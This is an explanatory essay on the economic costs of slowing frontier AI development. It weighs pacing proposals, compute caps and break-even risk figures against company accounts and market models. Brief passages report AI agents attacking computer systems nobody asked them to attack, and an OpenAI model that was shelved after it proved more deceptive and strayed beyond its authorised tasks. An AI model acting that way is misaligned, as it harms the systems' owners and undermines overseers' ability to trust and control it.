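# The economic costs of slowing frontier AI, and how to weigh them against the risk of catastrophe

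## What would be slowed, what counts as a cost, and how cost is compared with risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the training and research that produce their successors. Only a few companies do this work, and the leaders are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Slowing them down would impose economic costs on the companies, their investors and the people who would have used the later models, but it might also lower the chance of a catastrophe. Economists have standard tools for comparing a cost with a reduction in risk, and regulators routinely apply them to things like car brakes and drinking water. It is harder to say whether these tools still work when the risk is a loss of human control over AI, which has never happened and which some informed people regard as fantasy.

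The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to do a growing part of the work of building the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what the industry calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier capabilities without stopping it, whereas a pause is a temporary stop.

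### What a company does with its compute

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models. A training run builds a model, and engineers measure the run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. Running a finished model for users is called inference. Research also uses a large share of compute, because finding a better way to train a model means testing many methods at a smaller scale.

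Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an illustrative company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research (including training), 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for classifiers that watch for misuse and 4 percent for other research, with 7 percent idle. In their slowed-down version, capability research falls to 19 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. This kind of restriction moves chips from research that earns nothing this year to customer service that earns revenue now. The company might even report higher revenue at first, if customers want that much more inference at close to today's prices, but the cost comes later because new models are delayed.

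### The forms a restriction can take

The bluntest way to enforce a pause described in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile data for later training, and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

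A training-compute cap forbids any run above a set number of operations. This differs from the compute thresholds already in law, such as the one in the EU AI Act. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties, but the run itself stays legal. Frontier runs need thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide, and this makes a cap easier to enforce. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just under the cap in three years would match the capability of a run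 27 times larger today.

Another approach limits the share of compute that goes to capability research, but not the number of chips a company can own. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the Project would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay for all of the work and give its competitors the findings. Larsen and Dean propose a simpler 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

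A lag limits which models companies may use for AI research. The AI Futures Project's version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The cost depends on how much of the research AI has taken over. It is small if the newest model helps only slightly more than last year's, but large if new models are speeding research up enormously. Sceptics of runaway self-improvement should therefore expect a lag to cost little, which may make it easier to pass than a cap.

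A risk ceiling replaces these stand-ins with a direct cap on the catastrophe hazard, meaning the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project's example is about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which compounds to a combined risk of roughly 40 percent over seventeen months. The Project admits that this is an enormous risk to license, noting that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight-hours. Its defence is that development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in the same example. A ceiling rewards anything that makes AI safer, including methods other than delay. But it requires someone to estimate the hazard. Companies will press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it dislikes.

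Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed tying limits to pretraining loss, which is easier to measure and shows how badly a raw model predicts text. Companies would agree on a series of loss levels and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a matching milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and raising some doubts. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

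### From a two-week wait to a halt of decades

Amodei's proposals are relatively mild. His September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

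In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for US legislation. Much of the outline concerns risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but two parts would slow development directly. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a significantly more capable model could not be used to improve its successors. The other is a set of capability thresholds that block training or deployment when safety has not kept up, as summarized in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

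Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has moved its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), linked the gap between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure on AI companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

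Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed, and then slowly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing Amodei to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who proposes to ease off the accelerator.

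The strictest detailed plan is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some models released by 2025 already exceed the upper limit; DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. Because better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained under the cap, the draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Existing models would stay in use, and work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. The halt might last decades.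 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice AI capabilities, end the American lead, leak secrets through inspections, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and cause losses for industry and financial markets.

A plan from the policy institute IFP specifies in advance which kinds of automated AI research would carry severe risks, and would shift resources away from them only if companies cross a threshold.

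President Trump was the most powerful opponent of slowing in September. Two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In a call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" (Compton, 2026, *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit, dismisses AI fears*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his position to the contest with China, a preference for minimal regulation, and a belief among his allies that the companies' fears are overblown or self-serving. The White House has since partly changed its position, and Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

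The charge of self-interest is relevant to the cost of slowing. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but argues that slowing frontier AI would also give the leading ones a strategic advantage. If he is right, they would recover part of what slowing costs them.

### Four kinds of cost

People who argue about the price of slowing AI often have different quantities in mind, and the figures can differ enormously.

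Spending by firms is the money they spend to comply, on auditors, security and safety staff. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Their salaries may not change, but society gives up the capability work they would have done. Their wages measure that loss only if they were paid what the work was worth.

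Losses to shareholders are falls in a company's market value, which reflect lower expected profits. If a rule binds one company and its customers go to a rival, its shares fall and the rival's rise, but the country may be hardly poorer. Share prices also respond to other news. By Parekh's account, Anthropic's stock rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, but that doesn't show that delay has no economic cost.

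Lost output is the goods and services the economy fails to produce, valued at market prices, as in gross domestic product (GDP). Lost welfare also includes what people would have gained beyond the price they paid, and things such as health that are mostly not bought and sold. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. His death would barely change GDP, but it would count among the largest possible losses of welfare.

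These quantities overlap, so adding them up counts the same loss more than once. Lost profits are already part of lost output, and the fall in the share price largely reflects the present value of those same profits. The cost also depends on where the compute for safety research comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the chips would otherwise have served customers, those customers lose services now, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research delays the new capabilities.

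### Losing once, losing time, losing for good

Economists compare losses in different years using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits. For example, $100 due in ten years counts as $74 today at a rate of 3 percent and $51 at 7 percent.

If a botched audit shut some data centres for a month, the loss would be one-off, because that month's work would be lost but later output would not change. Now suppose that a new generation of AI would add $320 billion a year to American output, starting now and continuing indefinitely. If it arrives a year late, the country loses the first year's $320 billion but receives the same amount every year after that. This loss is the cost of delay, the present value of the benefits lost because a capability comes later. If the new generation never arrives, the country loses $320 billion every year. At a discount rate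 of 3 percent, the present value of that loss is $320 billion divided by 0.03, or about $10.7 trillion, which is about 33 times the cost of the one-year delay.

Both sides sometimes confuse delaying AI's benefits with losing them. Opponents of slowing count the whole value of AI as the cost of a delay, while supporters assume that any delay will be made up later. If AI's yearly benefit is growing, a late start leaves output lower at every later date than it would otherwise have been. Even when the economy gets the benefits later, a delay can be a permanent loss for an individual, as it was for Amodei's father.

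### The break-even sum

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. Economists include deaths in this calculation by using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use similar figures, often somewhat higher.

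The basic test is then short. Restrict if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the restriction. Dividing C by L gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in probability that would justify the cost.

Suppose a restriction costs the United States 1 percent of GDP for one year. GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so the cost, C, is $320 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million or so Americans, and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss, L, is $3,400 trillion. The restriction breaks even if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.32/3,400, or 0.000094, which is about 1 in 11,000.

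That threshold is very low for anyone who takes the danger seriously, but estimates of the danger differ sharply. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. Someone who agrees should support the restriction if they believe it would lower the chance to even 9.99 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should reject the restriction, because even eliminating the risk entirely would not justify the cost.

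If the restriction lowered output by 1 percent permanently, the cost would be the $10.7 trillion worked out above instead of $320 billion, and the break-even would rise to about 1 in 320. With the $320 billion cost, counting all eight billion people in the world at the same $10 million each lowers the break-even to 1 in 250,000.

L is the least reliable number here. At $3,400 trillion, it is more than a century of American GDP, so nobody could pay it, and a value inferred from tiny changes in individual risk may mean little when everyone dies at once. It also leaves out whatever people think extinction destroys beyond the lives of those now living. Still, cutting L to a tenth only moves the break-even to about 1 in 1,100, so the conclusion holds even if L is much too high.

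### When the restriction does nothing, or does harm

It is much less robust to errors in Δp, the difference a restriction makes to the risk, which can be zero however large the danger is. Extra time lowers risk only if somebody can use it. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how stronger ones might go wrong.

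A restriction's stated length is also a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Repeated delays add up, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait after every new model would add up to about four months. If a six-week postponement delays progress by only three days, its benefit is small, but so is its cost to future users, who get their models three days late.

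A restriction can also create risks of its own. If q is the added chance of some equally bad outcome that it brings about, the test becomes

(Δp − q) × L > C

The usual candidate for q is China taking the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, finds this fear exaggerated, because the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which a slowdown in research need not reduce. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. A global halt carries different dangers, including that a secret state project could overtake everyone who complied and that a government could use inspection powers against its own citizens.

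The low break-even figure makes these side effects matter more. If lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 11,000 is worth $320 billion, then raising it by the same amount does $320 billion of harm, and no one can measure the chance of a war or a secret project nearly that precisely.

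## Company accounts and official impact assessments: what restrictions cost developers

Governments usually estimate the cost of a new rule by counting hours. Officials list the tasks the rule requires, such as testing a product or writing documentation, and estimate how long each one takes. They multiply the hours by a wage, by the number of times a year a firm must do the task, and by the number of firms. If a report takes 100 hours at €40 an hour, and 1,000 firms must file it twice a year, the cost is €8 million a year. Officials then subtract the cost of any work the firms would have done anyway. This method suits paperwork but is much less useful for a rule that stops a company from doing something, because there are few hours to count.

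### The European estimate

The European Commission used this method in its 2021 impact assessment of the proposed AI Act, which set requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value.

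The consultants' underlying study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda and colleagues, 2021), puts the cost higher for a firm starting from nothing, at €29,277 per system, or 17 percent of the system's value. A firm with no quality management system (written procedures for designing and checking its products) would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

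One critic, Mueller (2021), used the higher figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to estimate a cost of €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost a fifth. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who had worked on the original study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They accepted the same cost per system but said he had applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, when only 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk. That correction alone divides the total by between 7 and 20. They added that many firms already did much of the required work.

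The argument had little to do with frontier AI, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the later negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission estimated that a package simplifying its digital rules would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure also covers rules on data and cybersecurity, so it is almost no help in estimating what a frontier developer pays.

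### What the American state laws require

Three American states have written laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

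State fiscal analyses generally cover costs to the state's budget but not to companies, so an estimate for developers has to rely on assumptions. For example, a company with 50 full-time compliance staff, at $1 million each including overheads, and $25 million in audit fees would spend $75 million a year.

The assumed compliance cost of $75 million is small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which cites its amended prospectus for selling shares to the public. At that pace, $75 million is about 0.1 percent of a year's revenue, and a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. If the actual compliance cost is ten times the assumed figure, the laws still cost Anthropic only about 1 percent of revenue.

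Audits would cost far more if a company had to wait for the result before releasing a model, but most of that cost would come from the delay and very little from the auditor's fee. Similarly, checking how companies use their chips would cost much less than obeying a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and have an independent auditor check the totals. This would take software and staff, while obeying the cap would mean redirecting billions of dollars' worth of computing.

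### Where the compute goes

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, the hypothetical $75 million compliance bill would equal about sixteen hours of this spending.

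Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of the bill went on serving customers, according to the estimate Downing (2026) takes from the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

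The split between research and serving customers varies between companies and over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute for research and half to serve customers, with a larger share going to research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which makes research about 60 percent of the two combined. That is close to the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's illustration, so their invented company is fairly realistic. But small differences between these figures mean little, because they come from different kinds of evidence.

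Developers also spend research compute on much more than the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. They converted the operations in each run into chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost was estimated at between $5 million and $51 million.

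A cap on the size of training runs would therefore apply directly to only a small part of the research budget. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that never reach the public. Some of that work would be pointless if nobody could train the larger model it was meant for, but much of it would continue and improve the permitted runs. A cap on all capability research would apply to the whole budget and cost correspondingly more.

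Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes around 70 percent of all compute, safety research gets about 4 percent of the total. The AI Futures Project would reserve 25 percent. To reach that level, Anthropic would have to shift about a fifth of its compute to safety work. That compute is worth some $8 billion a year at its current rate of spending, over a hundred times the hypothetical compliance bill. One week in July may not be representative of the year, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to change if the industry coordinated on pacing.

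The $8 billion is the price of the chips, which Anthropic would be paying for in any case. The real cost is whatever the chips would otherwise have produced. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Larsen and Dean's example cuts the compute for capability research by 70 percent. If labour stays the same, the formula predicts that progress would slow by only about 42 percent, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems now do some of the research labour and run on the same chips. The formula's exponents are also a modelling choice that nobody has measured with much precision.

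### Why a slowdown could raise profits at first

Under American accounting rules, companies generally record research spending as an expense when they incur it, so cutting research immediately raises reported profit.

Anthropic lost $567 million from operations in its third quarter, after making $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. If a limit on research had freed enough of its existing chips to replace an eighth of those short-term purchases, the operating loss would have disappeared.

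This depends on chips being interchangeable between research and customer service, which they are to some extent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software, built over several years, that distributes Anthropic's workloads among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But some chips suit research better than customer service, and Anthropic may not have been able to cancel the short-term contracts. It is also unclear how much of the expensive compute was for customers.

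The later cost could be much larger. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay had set that growth back by three months, the company would have lost $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter alone, and similar or larger amounts in later quarters for as long as growth continued. This is close to a worst case, because some of the growth came from customers using existing models more, which a delay in new models would not have stopped.

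Slower growth would hurt Anthropic because many of its costs are fixed. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments lies outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Customers have committed to far less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of the money even if its AI is little used, while many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

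Anthropic could still easily afford a two-month delay. The payments are spread over as much as two decades, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A ten-year halt would be harder to afford, because Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to grow very fast.

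The cost also depends on whether rivals slow down too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also infers that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it can't get AI to improve AI. A company that slows alone may permanently lose customers, whereas if everyone slows, most of those customers stay and the companies lose mainly the extra sales that better models would have brought.

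### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

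Customers therefore waited weeks for a better model, and the one they received may have been better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI lost any extra sales GPT-6.1 would have brought in during that time. It also lost some of the value of the work that went into the model, though its engineers could presumably reuse much of that work.

An earlier release, GPT-5, can be used to estimate roughly what such a gap costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, and spent $4 billion on the compute to serve customers, leaving $2 billion before staff, marketing and other costs. But the $6 billion covers everything OpenAI sold, including older models and subscriptions that people would have kept anyway. If a tenth of it depended on having GPT-5, a one-month delay would have cost well under $200 million in revenue, and less in profit. If half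 of it did, the figure would be five times as high. Nobody outside the company knows which is closer, and OpenAI's sales have grown a lot since.

GPT-6.1 is also unusual because OpenAI chose the delay itself. The company presumably expected to lose more by releasing the model than by holding it back, since a business customer may well switch to a competitor if its AI agent exceeds its instructions. Part of the cost of the delay was therefore the cost of fixing a faulty product. A law that held back a model its developer considered safe would impose a cost without that expected saving. The episode shows that a leading developer can withdraw a model weeks before its release and continue operating.

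### Who pays

The direct costs fall on very few companies. The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and few companies meet both conditions. Epoch AI's comparison of five leading developers suggests who would bear the cost of a limit on compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The first three had almost three quarters of the total. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

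Most of their suppliers are large too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. By Forlini's account, Broadcom may be financing $42 billion of Anthropic's own data-centre programme, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Existing contracts protect these companies at first, since Anthropic must pay whether or not it needs the chips. They would suffer if Anthropic stopped signing new contracts or could not honour the old ones. Their shareholders might suffer sooner, because share prices respond to expected orders.

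Anthropic has many customers, but the biggest matter most. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of those brought in more than $10 million each. A slowdown would leave customers with the models they already have. If it moved chips from research to serving customers, they might get faster responses or lower prices for a while.

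Customers would have to wait for some price cuts, however. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic gave up about $600 million in revenue through contract discounts and through price reductions that came with new model versions. Customers would have saved less without the new versions, although competition might have forced some of the same cuts on the older models.

Restrictions could hurt or help smaller developers. Rules with fixed costs hit them hardest. A quality management system costing €330,000 would take 3 percent of a year's sales from a firm with a turnover of €10 million, but a negligible share of Google's. New York's revenue threshold avoids this problem by exempting small firms. A limit that applied only to the leaders could help the firms behind them, which would have more time to catch up and can learn from the leaders which methods work. Denain and Wu looked for signs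 of this in the Chinese companies' budgets and found only weak evidence. Small companies that build their products on another company's frontier model would have to wait along with its other customers.

Whether it matters that so few companies would pay depends on fairness and politics as much as economics. Payments between companies mostly cancel out in the total cost. If Anthropic cancels a $1 billion order for computing, the supplier loses $1 billion of revenue and Anthropic saves the same amount. Society loses only the difference between what the chips would have produced for Anthropic and what they produce for whoever uses them instead.

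### What the accounts leave out

A company's accounts record only what customers paid. If a hospital pays $100,000 for an AI system that saves it $1 million, only the $100,000 appears in the developer's revenue. The accounts also omit harm to outsiders, including any harm that a delay prevents.

The biggest thing these figures leave out is anything nobody has built yet. Someone using Anthropic's 2023 accounts to estimate the cost of a permanent halt would have found a small company that spent $433 million on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much every two and a half days, almost all of it from models that did not exist in 2023.

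## Market prices and investment data: what a slowdown would do to investors and demand

Share prices, unlike company accounts, depend partly on products that nobody has built yet, because a share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. If governments announced a pause, share prices would show within hours how much investors expected to lose. No government has done so, so the available evidence comes from economic models and from days when a slowdown began to look more likely.

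### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, modeled a pause in AI development, partly because he was concerned about his own AI shares. In his scenario, an international agency drastically restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. During the pause, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed and spending on training falls by 90 percent, although cheaper compute leads customers to buy more inference. Robotics continues much as before. After the pause, AI improves at half the speed it would have reached without regulation.

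The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, immediately loses 27.8 percent, or about $20 trillion. A year later it is still down 17.6 percent.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
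| Non-AI companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

The hyperscalers are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which run huge data centres. McCluskey expects shares in non-AI companies to fall too, during a short panic in which some people who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. He expects these companies' shares to recover almost all their losses within a year.

The losses are this large because McCluskey assumes that without a pause, markets in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. AI revenue would reach $200 trillion, more than six times the size of today's US economy. Anyone who expects less from AI should expect a pause to cost investors less. McCluskey admits that some of his assumptions are fairly arbitrary. When he varies how central AI is to growth and how much its value depends on new training runs, the immediate fall ranges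 from 18.9 to 35.9 percent.

### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

In the model, a one-year pause cuts the index by 27.5 percent and a four-year pause by 29.6 percent. Regulation after the pause makes more difference than the pause's length. The index falls by 24.5 percent if AI then improves at 75 percent of its unrestricted speed, and by 30.3 percent if it improves at 30 percent of that speed.

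McCluskey's revenue projections suggest why. In the first year of the pause, AI revenue shrinks by 2 percent instead of growing by 63 percent. In the second year of the pause, it grows by 33 percent. After the pause, growth rises only to 38 percent because regulation still holds it back. An extra year of pause therefore replaces a year of 38 percent growth with one of about 33 percent, which costs investors little. When the pause ends, AI revenue is half of what it would have been without one. Growth remains slower until 2040, when revenue is about an eighth of what it would have been.

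On these numbers, investors might prefer a four-year pause followed by light regulation to a one-year pause followed by strict regulation. But this depends on AI revenue growing quickly during the pause. A restriction that also stopped companies from improving and selling their existing models would cost more the longer it lasted.

### The $840 trillion figure

The model also gives an "implied" loss in AI sector value of $839.51 trillion, about 42 times the immediate market loss. This figure can't be a fall in share values, because the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause.

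The implied loss probably counts future years twice. The model adds up the AI revenue lost between 2028 and 2040 and discounts it to a present value of $111.93 trillion. The implied loss is almost exactly 7.5 times that. Investors sometimes value a company at 7.5 times its revenue, but they apply the multiple to a single year's revenue, as a shortcut for all the years to come, whereas the $111.93 trillion already includes thirteen years.

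The $111.93 trillion itself is easier to reconcile with the market loss, because only part of revenue is profit. If AI companies would have kept about 14 cents of each lost dollar as profit, they would lose $15.8 trillion of it, the same amount that AI shares immediately lose in the model. The match is loose, since these companies also buy from one another and the sum stops in 2040. It also depends on guesses about distant years, because 70 percent of the lost revenue, before discounting, falls in the final three years.

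### How much AI investment adds to growth

A slowdown could also hurt people who own no shares, if companies stopped building data centres. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that, before subtracting imports, investment in information technology, software and data centres made up 50.2 percent of US GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company buys a $100 server and $75 of that pays for imported parts, statisticians add $100 for the investment and subtract $75 for the imports, so GDP rises by $25. Computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's value, and most of that equipment is imported.

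Correcting for imports makes a big difference to estimates of AI's contribution to growth. For 2025, Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI's boost to the US economy at "basically zero", while another analyst, Joseph Politano, attributed 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2 percent growth to AI investment (Tom's Hardware, *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, estimates a larger contribution for early 2026. It adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts an estimate of net imports. This method attributes 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth to AI, or about a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the import correction, the share would be more than half.

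The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Menzie Chinn, Econbrowser, 2026) shows that AI-related investment and AI-related imports almost cancelled each other out.

Some of this variation is real, and some arises because the estimates define AI investment differently. The Fed economists include all software and power facilities, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Chinn leaves out data-centre construction, which mostly employs people in the United States. Together the estimates suggest that AI investment has recently contributed between almost nothing and a third of US growth, depending on the quarter. A limit on research would put only part of that contribution at risk, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers.

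### Would the resources go elsewhere?

Even the corrected figures don't show how far growth would fall without AI investment. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, complains that people subtract data centres from GDP and assume nothing else would change. He thinks the workers and materials that go into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. For example, electricians who wire data centres could wire houses.

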